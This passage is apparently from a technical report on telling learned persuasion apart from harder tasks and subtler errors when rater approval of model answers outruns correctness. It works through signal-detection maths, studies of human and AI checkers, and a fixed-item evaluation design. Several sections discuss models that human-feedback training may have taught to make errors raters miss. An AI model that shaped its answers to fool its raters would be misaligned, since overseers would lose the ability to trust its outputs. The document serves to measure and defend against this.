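In the standard version, impressions of right answers and impressions of wrong answers each follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 1. Sensitivity, written *d*′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two curves. The criterion is the position of the cut-off, measured from the midpoint between those averages. Textbooks usually write it *c*, but this report uses *k* because *c* already stands for correctness. A rater with a *k* of zero is neutral, one with a negative *k* leans towards approval, and one with a positive *k* leans towards rejection.

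If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, the false approval rate (*f*) and false rejection rate (*m*) are

*f* = Φ(−*k* − *d*′/2)

*m* = Φ(*k* − *d*′/2).

A developer who has measured *f* and *m* can work backwards. With *z* as the inverse of Φ,

*d*′ = *z*(1 − *m*) − *z*(*f*)

*k* = −[*z*(1 − *m*) + *z*(*f*)]/2.

The table below starts with a neutral rater whose *d*′ is 2, then shows three changes that each raise *f* from 15.9% to 30.9%. The last two columns give the gap in percentage points when 40% and when 70% of answers are right.

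| | *d*′ | *k* | *f* | *m* | Gap, 40% right | Gap, 70% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | +3.2 | −6.3 |
| Lower sensitivity | 1 | 0 | 30.9% | 30.9% | +6.2 | −12.3 |
| More lenient criterion | 2 | −0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | +15.8 | +4.6 |
| More convincing wrong answers | 1.5 | −0.25 | 30.9% | 15.9% | +12.2 | −1.9 |

When raters are less able to tell right answers from wrong ones (lower sensitivity), both error rates rise equally. The gap then rises if most answers are wrong, because the extra false approvals outnumber the extra false rejections, and falls if most are right. A more lenient criterion raises the gap at any level of correctness, because it adds false approvals and removes false rejections. Under this account, approval can exceed correctness on hard tasks only if raters lean towards approval or the model gets more than half of those tasks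 wrong.

In the last row, the rater's cut-off and impressions of right answers stay the same, but wrong answers look better than before. Both *d*′ and *k* change, even though the rater is no more lenient. This could happen because the model has learned to persuade raters or because mistakes are harder to see on the new tasks, so the two measures describe raters' errors without identifying their cause.

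### Why uncertain raters approve more

A rater can become more lenient on hard tasks without being careless. Suppose that, before checking, a rater believes an answer has a probability *p* of being right. An impression of *x*, measured from the midpoint, multiplies the odds that the answer is right by *e* to the power *d*′*x*. To make as few mistakes as possible, the rater should approve whenever the resulting odds are better than even, which puts the cut-off at

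*k* = −ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]/*d*′.

The best cut-off moves further in the direction of the rater's prior belief as *d*′ gets smaller. If a rater expects 80% of answers to be right and has a *d*′ of 2, the best cut-off is −0.69, and the rater approves 38% of wrong answers (*f*) and rejects 4.5% of right ones (*m*). If *d*′ is only 1, the best cut-off is −1.39, *f* rises to 81%, and *m* falls to 3%. When 80% of answers are right, this less sensitive rater gives the correct verdict about 81% of the time, compared with 80% for approving every answer unread.

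The rater should also expect less of the model on hard tasks. Suppose the model is right on only 40% of them, and *d*′ is 1. A rater who knows this should set *k* at about +0.4, which gives an *f* of 18% and an *m* of 46%, so approval falls 7.5 points below correctness. A rater who still expects 80% of answers to be right will approve 81% of the wrong ones, and approval will exceed correctness by about 48 points. The effect of difficulty on the gap therefore depends heavily on whether raters expect the model to fail on hard tasks and judge its answers accordingly.

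Limited time can have a similar effect. Suppose raters approve any answer they don't have time to check. When they check, they catch 90% of wrong answers and reject 5% of right ones, whether the task is easy or hard. If they have time to check 90% of answers to easy tasks but only 30% of answers to hard ones, *f* rises from 19% to 73%, while *m* falls from 4.5% to 1.5%.

### Recognising hard tasks without rejecting more answers

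Zhou and colleagues, whose anagram and chemistry examples appear earlier, also studied how people judge models' outputs as tasks get harder. Their 32 models date from 2020 to 2023: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific collaboration.

The models did five types of task:

- adding numbers of up to 100 digits;
- solving anagrams of 3 to 20 letters;
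- naming the largest city within a given distance of another city;
- answering multiple-choice science questions, from basic to graduate level;
- transforming information, such as putting a patient's prescribed drugs into alphabetical order.

For each type of task, the researchers looked for a measure of difficulty that matched people's expectations. They used the number of carries for additions, the number of letters for anagrams, and how little known the starting city was for cities. For the science questions they used human ratings of difficulty, and for the transformations a combination of text length and the amount of editing. They used a first human study to put all five measures on the 0-to-100 scale of expected human failure.

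Each model answered every question in 15 different wordings, and about 4.2 million answers were scored automatically. Correctness generally fell as difficulty rose, so people's expectations helped predict where the models would fail. But the models also made mistakes on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

Later models often gave wrong answers where earlier ones had avoided the question, even when the question was hard. The early GPT-3 models often failed to answer the question, whereas GPT-4 almost always gave an answer. In a hypothetical example, an old release attempts 50 of 100 hard questions and gets 15 right, while a new one attempts all 100 and gets 40 right. If raters approve 60% of the wrong answers from each, false approvals rise from 21 to 36, even though the new release is more accurate and no more persuasive.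 However, the older models' non-answers were not consistently limited to hard questions, so the newer models also attempted more easy ones.

In a second human study, participants labelled models' outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. Zhou and colleagues report that people could recognise the hard questions but did not reject more answers to them, even though more of the answers were wrong. They found that the only areas in which participants rarely mistook wrong answers for right ones were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are usually straightforward to check.

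If raters keep rejecting the same share of answers while correctness falls, the gap between approval and correctness grows substantially. Suppose a model gets 80% of easy questions right, and raters approve 20% of its wrong answers and reject 5% of its right ones. They then approve 80% of answers overall. If correctness falls to 40% on hard questions and the raters' error rates stay the same, approval would fall to 50%. For approval to stay at 80% with the same false rejection rate, raters would have to approve 70% of wrong answers. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (*d*′) would fall from 2.5 to 1.1 and the criterion (*k*) from −0.4 to −1.1, meaning that raters would be both worse at telling right answers from wrong ones and more lenient.

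The survey doesn't establish that changes this large occurred. Participants may have said they were unsure about some hard answers instead of approving them. Zhou and colleagues also describe accepted wrong answers as a share of all the answers that models attempted. That share can rise because the model is wrong more often, even if people don't accept a larger share of its wrong answers.

The participants, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, were again mostly non-experts, and specialists might have rejected more of the wrong answers. The results also describe an early period of language models, since the study excluded systems that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. The researchers note that these systems may behave differently.

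### Advice carries more weight on hard tasks

Research on advice suggests one reason people might accept more answers on hard tasks. *Effects of task difficulty on use of advice* (Gino and Moore, 2007) reports two studies in which people gave too much weight to others' advice on difficult tasks and too little on easy ones, whether they received the advice automatically or had to ask for it.

These results need some caution because *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice* has a page on Many Co-Authors. This project asks Francesca Gino's co-authors whether she was involved in collecting the data for their joint studies, and lets them explain retraction decisions and describe any replication attempts.

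*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) provides separate evidence from three preregistered experiments with about 1,500 people. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph of a crowd, received advice, and then estimated again. The hard photographs showed up to 5,000 people, and each easy one was an enlarged quarter of a hard one. The researchers told participants that the advice came either from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or from the average guess of 5,000 other people.

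The study measured the weight each person gave to the advice as the change in their estimate divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. For example, someone who first guesses 200, is advised that the answer is 400, and then says 300 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

In the first experiment, participants gave advice 0.15 more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones, or 0.08 more after the researchers adjusted for other factors. They also gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm. This preference was slightly stronger on hard photographs, by 0.035 to 0.038 in each of the three experiments.

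Giving advice more weight was a good strategy in the first two experiments, because the advice was always correct. In the third, half of the advice was double the true number. Participants gave accurate advice 0.11 more weight than inaccurate advice, but the estimated interaction between accuracy and difficulty was −0.146. Given how Bogert and colleagues coded the variables, this suggests that participants' preference for accurate advice largely disappeared on hard photographs. If so, participants became less sensitive to the accuracy of advice as they relied on it more.

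The evidence on how difficulty affects reliance on algorithms is mixed. Bogert and colleagues cite one earlier study in which difficulty did not affect people's preference for algorithmic advice and another in which people relied less on algorithms as tasks became harder. Estimating the size of a crowd also differs from checking an argument or a program. A participant can move an estimate halfway towards the advice, but a rater usually has to approve or reject the whole answer.

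### Deference to AI answers

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to a rater's work. Each of 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial answer, discussed the question with a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then gave a final answer. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had asked the model the questions directly beforehand, and they chose each participant's four so that it had answered exactly three correctly.

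Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but the model on its own scored 75%. The discussions made participants more confident in the model's original answer whether it was right or wrong. On average, the odds they gave to that answer rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of sensitivity and the criterion. Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's original answer was wrong, and incorrectly in the other 62.5%. Their overall accuracy implies that they were correct in about 82% of the cases in which the model was right. If agreeing with the model counts as approval, *d*′ is about 0.6 and *k* is about −0.6. Participants could barely tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, and they tended to accept both.

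Not all of the 72 successes came from good checking. In 20, the model contradicted its original answer during the discussion and supported the correct one, so participants could have been right by following it. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the answer by questioning it in different ways.

Participants would have been more accurate overall if they had always accepted the model's original answer, but they would have caught none of its mistakes. Paying raters for overall accuracy could therefore encourage them to defer to a model that is usually right. Recchia and colleagues tested a different incentive, a bonus for lines of questioning that another AI could imitate successfully, and found no significant effect on accuracy or deference.

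Half of the participants also saw arguments for both possible answers before the discussion. This group moved less towards the model's original answer and was more accurate when that answer was wrong. But its overall accuracy did not improve significantly more than the other group's, and its final probabilities were less well calibrated. In a second study, participants went online to research the claims in a model's long answers, and became more confident in the answers even when those answers were wrong.

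*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar level of deference on 122 items from a low-confidence subset. People who saw an AI model's suggestions adopted 77% of the correct ones and 61% of the incorrect ones, which corresponds to a *d*′ of about 0.5 and a *k* of about −0.5. The researchers did not find the same pattern when participants worked on smaller parts of a task without seeing the model's answers. This result and the one from Recchia and colleagues come only from difficult questions, so they show that checking can be poor on such questions but not how much worse it gets as difficulty rises.

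People can also defer when mistakes are easy to see. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. The researchers randomly told teachers that the mark came from a colleague or an AI system, and varied whether the exercise deserved an 8 or a 2. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting.

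When the exercise deserved 8, teachers' revised marks were 1.4 points from the fair mark on average if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI system had. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.3 points. When the exercise deserved 2, the average distance was 1.9 points if teachers thought the mark came from a colleague and 1.8 if they thought it came from an AI system, and the difference was not statistically significant.

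The AI label therefore made teachers more willing to accept a mark that was too low, but had no clear effect on whether they accepted one that was too high. The second estimate was imprecise, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. Approving a wrong answer is more like accepting a mark that is too high, so the result is weak evidence that raters approve wrong answers because they come from an AI. Goulas and colleagues did not vary how hard the marks were to check, so their results cannot show whether the AI label matters more when mistakes are harder to find.

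Seeing a model fail could make people more careful about trusting it, especially if the task was easy. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 adults in the United States. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the right diagram.

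The average bid fell from $0.27 after one mistake to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The average bid was $0.23 when the mistakes were on easy diagrams and $0.25 when they were on hard ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected mistakes on easy diagrams to reduce use more. On a separate survey measure, participants did expect AI to perform worse for them after mistakes on easy diagrams than after mistakes on hard ones.

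Bids measure people's willingness to use a tool, not their ability to check its work. But if raters' trust also depends more on how many mistakes they have seen than on where those mistakes occurred, they will trust a model more on hard tasks when it becomes more accurate on easy ones. In the earlier calculation, *p* would then rise on tasks where the model had not improved, and raters would approve more of its wrong answers.

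There is little direct evidence on this point. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's reliance on AI, notes that studies often leave out task difficulty even though it can significantly affect how people behave.

### AI checkers reject more right answers

AI models that check answers make a different kind of mistake on hard problems. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, each as both solver and checker, on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. It measured each problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it, with 64 attempts per model, and divided the problems into four equal groups by difficulty.

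As problems became harder, the checkers accepted a smaller share of the right answers (*m* rose), but their ability to catch wrong answers showed no clear trend (*f* did not consistently change). This pattern held across model families and subjects. In further tests on models that reason at length before answering, *m* again rose with difficulty, but the results for *f* differed.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues trace much of the pattern to the way checkers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their result with the given answer. On hard problems, a checker's own solution is more often wrong, so it rejects correct answers that differ from its own. In the hard group, 39.1% of the checkers' false rejections involved a mistake of this kind.

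A rise in *m*, the share of right answers the checker rejects, narrows the gap, but harder problems also lower correctness, which can widen it. Suppose a checker approves 30% of wrong answers at any difficulty. On easy problems, the model is right 80% of the time and the checker rejects 5% of right answers, so the gap is 2 points. On hard problems, the model is right 40% of the time and the checker rejects 30% of right answers, so the gap is 6 points. If the checker still rejected 5% of right answers on hard problems, the gap would be 16 points.

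This invented checker becomes less sensitive on hard problems (*d*′ falls from about 2.2 to 1.0) and stricter (*k* rises from about −0.6 to zero). It would reject 18% of answers to easy problems and 54% of answers to hard ones. Unlike this checker, the people in the 2024 survey by Zhou and colleagues did not reject more answers as difficulty rose.

One possible reason is that non-experts often cannot attempt a hard problem. Without their own solution to compare with the model's, they may judge the answer by how plausible it sounds or how much they trust the model. Experts who work out their own solutions might make mistakes more like those of the AI checkers, and reject correct answers that differ from their own. None of the experiments described here tested this by giving experts and non-experts the same answers at several levels of difficulty.

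AI checkers are a poor substitute for human raters when a developer wants to estimate how much of the growth in the approval–correctness gap comes from harder tasks. If the developer's raters accept answers they cannot check, while the AI checkers reject those answers, the estimate will be too low, and the developer may wrongly attribute the rest of the growth to learned persuasion.

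## Why the remaining errors of a stronger model are harder to catch

Giving two releases the same questions keeps the task mix constant, but it doesn't make their wrong answers comparable. A stronger release gets more of the easy questions right, so a larger share of its remaining errors are on hard questions, where raters miss mistakes more often. Even when both releases fail the same question, the stronger one may make a mistake that is harder to see.

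### Same items, different errors

Suppose the two releases from the task-mix example answer the same 200 items, 100 easy and 100 hard. As before, raters approve 20% of wrong answers on easy items and 60% on hard ones, whichever release wrote them.

| | Wrong, old | Wrong and approved, old | Wrong, new | Wrong and approved, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 20 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Hard items | 70 | 42 | 60 | 36 |
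| All items | 90 | 46 | 65 | 37 |

The new release gives 65 wrong answers, down from 90, and raters approve 37 of them, down from 46. The approval–correctness gap, which subtracts the right answers raters reject from the wrong answers they approve, narrows from 18.75 to 13.1 points. But the false approval rate (*f*), the share of wrong answers that raters approve, rises from 51.1% to 56.9%.

This rise in the false approval rate is a selection effect. The rate covers only wrong answers, and the two releases get different items wrong. Hard items make up 78% of the old release's errors and 92% of the new one's, so the new release's overall rate is closer to the 60% rate for hard items.

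The gap avoids this problem because it is computed over every item for both releases. But the gap also changes when correctness changes, so a developer looking for persuasion needs the false approval rate, which selection distorts.

Calculating *f* separately for easy and hard items solves the problem here because the example treats all hard items as equally hard to check. In real data, items within a difficulty level vary. If a stronger release solves the easier of the "hard" items first, its remaining errors will again be on the hardest ones. Narrower levels reduce this effect but leave fewer wrong answers in each level.

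### Items that both releases get wrong

A developer can remove this part of the problem by comparing false approval rates only on questions that both models got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did in one of their analyses. Both rates then cover the same questions.

If the two releases fail independently at each difficulty level, they will both be wrong on about one easy item (20% × 5% of 100) and 42 hard ones (70% × 60% of 100). Raters would approve about 59% of each release's answers to these 43 items, so the apparent rise in *f* disappears. It should, since neither release is more persuasive than the other.

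The main drawback of using only both-wrong items is the small sample. With one independent verdict per answer, the difference between two false approval rates on 43 items has a standard error of about 11 points, so a real ten-point rise could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take about 770 both-wrong items, which requires a test of about 3,600 items. The number of both-wrong items also shrinks as models improve. If the new release got 80% of hard items right instead of 40%, only about 15 of the 200 items would remain.

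Both-wrong items are also unrepresentative. Hard items make up half of the test but 98% of the both-wrong set, so the comparison would barely measure persuasion on easy questions. Each pair of releases also has a different both-wrong set, so a five-point rise between the first and second releases and another between the second and third don't add up to a ten-point rise.

Mistakes in the answer key can also make raters seem to have been fooled when they rightly approved an answer. If the key is wrong for four of the 200 items and both releases answer those items correctly, all four will appear in the both-wrong set. They make up about 9% of that set, though only 2% of the test.

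Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) selected 319 medical exam questions for *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of datasets with expert notes on errors. They chose the questions so that GPT-4's answers disagreed with the answer key on 80% of them. Two clinicians also answered each question, and in 97 cases neither chose the key's answer. The researchers marked these questions as unreliable because they couldn't tell whether the clinicians were wrong, the key was wrong, or British and American medical practice differed.

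### Smaller mistakes on the same item

When both models answer the same question wrong, they can still make different mistakes. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 6 or 8. There are 166 multiples of 6 and 125 multiples of 8, and 41 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 166 + 125 − 41 = 250.

Consider a problem that asks how many integers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 6 or 8. A weak model might add 166 and 125 and answer 291, which counts some numbers twice. A stronger model might subtract the overlap but count multiples of 48 instead of 24, so that it subtracts 20 and answers 271. A rater who checks only whether the model dealt with double counting would reject the first answer and might approve the second. The stronger model's mistake is harder to catch because it is smaller and comes late in a mostly sound argument, and it can occur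 without any training in persuasion.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI reported early evidence of this effect in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained five models of different capability to summarise a particular aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. Human labelers found something to criticise in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries but less than 70% of the strongest models'.

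Larger models write better summaries, which must explain part of that difference. But even among summaries in which labelers had found a flaw, model-written critiques were less often helpful when the summary came from a larger model. The trend was less clear on four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers and putting words in alphabetical order.

The models in this study learned by imitating human examples and were not rewarded for summaries that raters approved, so learned persuasion is an unlikely explanation. The comparison's main weakness is that it leaves out flaws that no labeler noticed, which matter most for the false approval rate.

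More recently, Zhou, Xu and colleagues also compared how well their AI checkers caught errors from each of the 15 models. To keep the problems the same for every model, they used only those that all the models had got wrong at least once, and drew one wrong answer per model for each problem. They repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results.

Wrong answers from stronger models were much harder to catch. On the same mathematics problems, one checker, Qwen2.5-72B, approved 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Stronger models' errors were also harder to catch in general knowledge and reasoning, and for nearly all the checkers.

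The researchers then used another model to look for obvious faults in 98,782 wrong answers: self-contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual mistakes, and missing final answers. Stronger models made fewer of these. In the cases the researchers examined closely, strong models tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a possible case, and then reason consistently from it.

The size of the drop for Qwen2.5-72B may be partly due to its belonging to the same model family as Qwen3-32B. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how easy each model's errors were to accept, the odds that a checker accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A checker that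 accepts 20% of other models' errors would therefore accept 37% to 68% of its own. Models from the same family might show a weaker version of this effect.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that stronger models' errors can be harder to catch on the same problems. But most of the models they tested had been instruction-tuned, which often includes human-feedback training, so their result doesn't show how much of the effect comes from capability alone.

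*EduPanel* (2026) provides evidence that people, too, miss smaller errors more often. The researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts whether they agreed with the ratings. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Errors in ratings have a natural measure of size, which errors in proofs and programs lack.

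### Errors in proofs and code

Studies of proofs and code suggest that the kind of error changes as models improve. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models write 200 proofs in a formal language that was new to them. Weaker models mostly made syntax errors, which a computer can detect without following the argument, while the strongest, including Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2, mostly made errors of meaning. Some weaker models' failures were also easy to see. For example, half of DeepSeek-V3's proofs contained words such as "skip" or "omit", often where it had left a gap.

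*Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy* (2026) reports similar evidence from a small analysis of code. Incorrect syntax caused 40% of the errors from the small model Qwen3-4B, and incorrect logic caused 20%. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, incorrect logic caused 70% of errors.

Models still make obvious mistakes, however. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) reports that every model it tested often made trivial errors in code, such as omitting a library import. Asking models to reason step by step reduced these errors but increased others that are typical of more complex code. A developer should therefore check which errors each release makes instead of assuming that a newer release makes subtler ones.

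A wrong proof can also mislead a checker by resembling a right one. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that an AI grader sometimes gave high marks to proofs that had all the expected parts but a false central claim. In one proof, OpenAI's o3 rewrote a key condition incorrectly, but several steps around it were correct.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a more extreme case. A human grader gave a flawed proof 2 marks out of 7. The AI model Kimi-K2.5 gave it 1.94 on average without a marking scheme, but the full 7 in all 16 attempts with one. The researchers suggest that weaker graders look for the features a marking scheme mentions and check the argument less closely. A stronger model is more likely to include those features even when its proof fails, so human raters working from a checklist may make the same mistake.

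### How to measure the size of an error

A developer who could measure the size of each error could compare errors of similar size from two releases. FindTheFlaws shows three ways to record the necessary information.

- **By first wrong step.** For mathematics and science questions, each solution has numbered steps, and the annotation gives the number of the step where the first error occurs.
- **By sentence.** For questions on law, surgery and Lojban, at least two experts independently reviewed every sentence and explained anything illogical, untrue or misleading.
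- **By description.** For medical exam questions and programming problems, experts described in words what was wrong with an answer or with an argument about a program.

Raters' descriptions of the problem help show whether they rejected an answer for the right reason. On the medical questions, one clinician rejected 44% of the flawed answers, a false approval rate of 56%. The clinician's description of the problem matched the main annotator's for only 34% of the flawed answers.

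Programmers did far better, identifying 98% of the flawed programs, even though the researchers had chosen those programs because GPT-4 missed their bugs. An error that one checker misses can therefore be easy for another to catch. Annotators who rejected a program had to supply a test case that it would fail, a quick check that medical answers don't allow.

#### First wrong step

Dividing the position of the first wrong step by the total number of steps roughly measures how far an answer got before it failed. An answer that first goes wrong at step nine of ten scores 0.9, and one that first goes wrong at step two scores 0.2.

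This measure ignores how many errors follow and how serious they are. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used a sample of proofs from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems in mathematics. Referees found 24 errors in 13 flawed proofs from that sample. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses human annotations to calculate the share of correct steps, which takes later errors into account. But a developer who uses this share has to decide whether a step that follows logically from an earlier mistake counts as correct.

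The position of an error is also a poor guide to how visible it is. The early mistakes that Zhou, Xu and colleagues describe would score low by position, even though the consistent reasoning after them made them hard to spot. Omissions are a particular problem because they may not belong to any one step. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest errors for both people and models to detect. The models tested caught 30–68% of omissions, compared with 70–94% of contradictions.

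Experts can also disagree about where an error begins. Recchia and colleagues gave an AI model the correct and flawed solutions to each question, then compared the first error it identified with the one the solution's writers had identified. The model agreed with the writers on 93% of the mathematics questions but only 74% of the science questions.

#### Share of unit tests passed

A developer can count how many unit tests a wrong program passes. A program that passes 33 of 34 tests seems closer to correct than one that passes none.

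The number of tests a program fails depends heavily on which tests someone chose to write. A misspelled word in the output could make a program fail every test, though a rater would notice it at once. A program that mishandles a rare input might fail one test or none. *SWE-ABS* (2026) examined 100 AI-written code changes that passed a benchmark's original tests but failed a stronger set. Of these, 47% had faulty logic and 35% fixed the main problem but missed unusual cases.

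#### Expert time to find the flaw

The time an expert needs to find an error is the most direct measure of how hard it is to catch, and it works for essays as well as for proofs and code. But collecting this measure takes a lot of expert time. The clinicians in FindTheFlaws reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each medical question, including finding the best answer themselves.

First Proof's scoring now takes into account that experts' time is scarce. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in research mathematics, reports that an incorrect proof in the project's third batch could receive a negative score, while a blank submission received zero for correctness. The rule penalises a system for making experts read a wrong proof, but it does not measure how long each flaw took to find.

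The time an expert takes to find an error depends on the expert and on how the model presents its answer, and it has no definite value if the expert never finds the error. Confident explanations might make an expert take 20 minutes to find a mistake that would otherwise take five. If a developer compares only errors that took equally long to find, they will remove part of the persuasive effect they were trying to detect. Giving the expert a plain version of the answer, such as a program without its comments, would reduce this problem. It would not work for an essay, because the argument and its presentation are hard to separate.

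None of the three measures captures how much an error matters. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) planted seven errors, one at a time, in a project that AI graders had given 95%. Only made-up data substantially lowered the average mark. A headline that misstated the main finding did not, nor did a causal claim based only on an association. A serious error can be easy to miss, so developers should record how serious an error is separately from how easy it is to notice.

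### When persuasion works through the choice of error

Even a perfect measure of error size would not always separate subtle errors from learned persuasion. Human-feedback training could teach a model to argue more confidently for the same mistake. It could also change which mistakes the model makes, because answers with errors that raters miss earn more reward than answers with errors they catch. This could happen even if the model does not represent the raters or intend to mislead them.

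Suppose a release gives 100 wrong answers on a test, 60 with obvious errors and 40 with subtle ones. Raters approve 20% of the answers with obvious errors and 70% of those with subtle errors. The table compares two ways the next release might differ.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Wrong answers approved | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old release | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40% |
| New release corrects 50 obvious errors | 10 | 40 | 30 | 60% |
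| New release replaces 40 obvious errors with subtle ones | 20 | 80 | 60 | 60% |

In both cases the false approval rate rises from 40% to 60%, even though raters are no more likely than before to approve either kind of error. If the new release corrects obvious errors, raters approve fewer wrong answers in total, which narrows the gap unless they also reject fewer right ones. If it replaces obvious errors with subtle ones, raters approve more wrong answers and the gap widens. The number of subtle errors therefore helps to distinguish correction from replacement.

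It does not show why subtle errors replaced obvious ones. Training on approval could have favoured errors that raters miss, but a more capable model could also get further into problems it still cannot solve. In the earlier counting problem, a model that moves from 291 to 271 has learned to account for overlaps, even if it still miscounts them. Under either explanation, comparing only errors of the same size would make the false approval rates equal, and would hide any persuasion that worked by making errors raters tend to miss.

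Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was meant to be hard to detect. Other labelers, who had no time limit, found the intended flaw only 27% of the time, or 45% with model-written critiques. Models trained on approval may make different errors from the ones people plant. Recchia and colleagues warn that the flaws in their datasets may not resemble those of a deceptive model, so raters' performance on planted errors may be a poor guide to how often they would miss errors a model has learned to make.

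Whether a rise in false approvals counts as learned persuasion depends on its cause, and two answers with the same subtle error can have different causes. A developer who finds that errors have become subtler therefore also needs evidence about training, such as a comparison with an equally capable model that was not trained on raters' approval.

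## Comparing releases on the same items

In a fixed-item design, every release answers the same items, and one pool of raters judges all the answers over the same period. This rules out changes in the task mix or the raters' habits as explanations of a widening gap, leaving subtler errors and learned persuasion as the main candidates for explaining a rise in the false approval rate (*f*).

### The procedure

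1. Freeze the items before seeing any of the new release's answers, with enough items at each level of difficulty and a verified answer for each. Every release then faces the same task mix, so a harder mix cannot explain a wider gap.
2. Generate answers from every release with the same instructions, tools and length limit. Differences in settings then cannot explain a difference in approval.
3. Have one pool of raters judge all the answers in the same few weeks, in random order and without knowing which release wrote them. Changes in raters' habits then affect every release alike, and raters cannot favour a release because of its reputation.
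4. Show each rater only one answer to any item. A rater who has already judged one answer knows the question better and may catch mistakes in another more easily.
5. Fix the time and tools that raters have for each answer, so that more hurried checking of one release cannot explain its higher *f*.
6. Report *f* and the false rejection rate (*m*) at each level of difficulty, and *f* again on the both-wrong items. This removes the selection effect that arises because a stronger release's errors fall on harder items.

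The same length limit can still affect models differently. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, gave 150 mathematics questions to three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models, with a limit of 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) per answer. Of Qwen's 450 answers, 49 hit the limit before reaching a final answer, compared with 5 of DeepSeek's 300. When the researchers raised the limit to 8,192 tokens for the DeepSeek models, none of those models' answers did.

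Raters can easily reject an unfinished answer, so a release that produces fewer of them can seem more persuasive. Suppose an old release gives 100 wrong answers, 30 of them unfinished. Raters reject all 30 and approve 40% of the rest, so *f* is 28%. If every wrong answer from the new release is complete and raters approve 40% of them, *f* rises 12 points to 40%, although the complete answers are no more convincing. The developer should set a generous limit and count unfinished answers separately.

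The developer can split raters into two groups so that no rater sees an item twice. Group A judges the old release's answers to odd-numbered items and the new release's answers to even-numbered items, and group B does the reverse. Each rater then judges both releases equally often, so a lenient rater raises approval for both. With three releases, the developer needs three groups.

Raters may recognize a release by its style even when its name is hidden. At the end of the study, the developer can ask raters to guess which answers came from the same release. If they do better than chance, their expectations about that release may have influenced their verdicts. Rewriting every answer in a common style would prevent this, but it could remove the persuasive wording whose effect the developer wants to measure.

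### Why old ratings cannot be reused

A developer may already have verdicts from when the old release came out, and reusing them would halve the rating work. But today's raters may be different people, or they may be more tired or trust the model more than they did then. Suppose the original raters approved 30% of the old release's wrong answers, while today's raters would approve 40% of the same answers. If today's raters also approve 40% of the new release's wrong answers, reusing the old verdicts would produce a false rise of ten points.

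People's habits change as they use AI tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with about 750 sessions. Some of this increase may come from people changing the default setting, which requires them to approve each action.

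Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. Approving an action is also different from judging an answer correct, so these figures don't show that *f* rises with experience, only that verdicts collected a year apart may come from people who check in different ways.

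Habits can also change within a single session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a company study in which 1,053 paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Random ordering spreads this effect evenly across releases, and shorter sessions reduce it.

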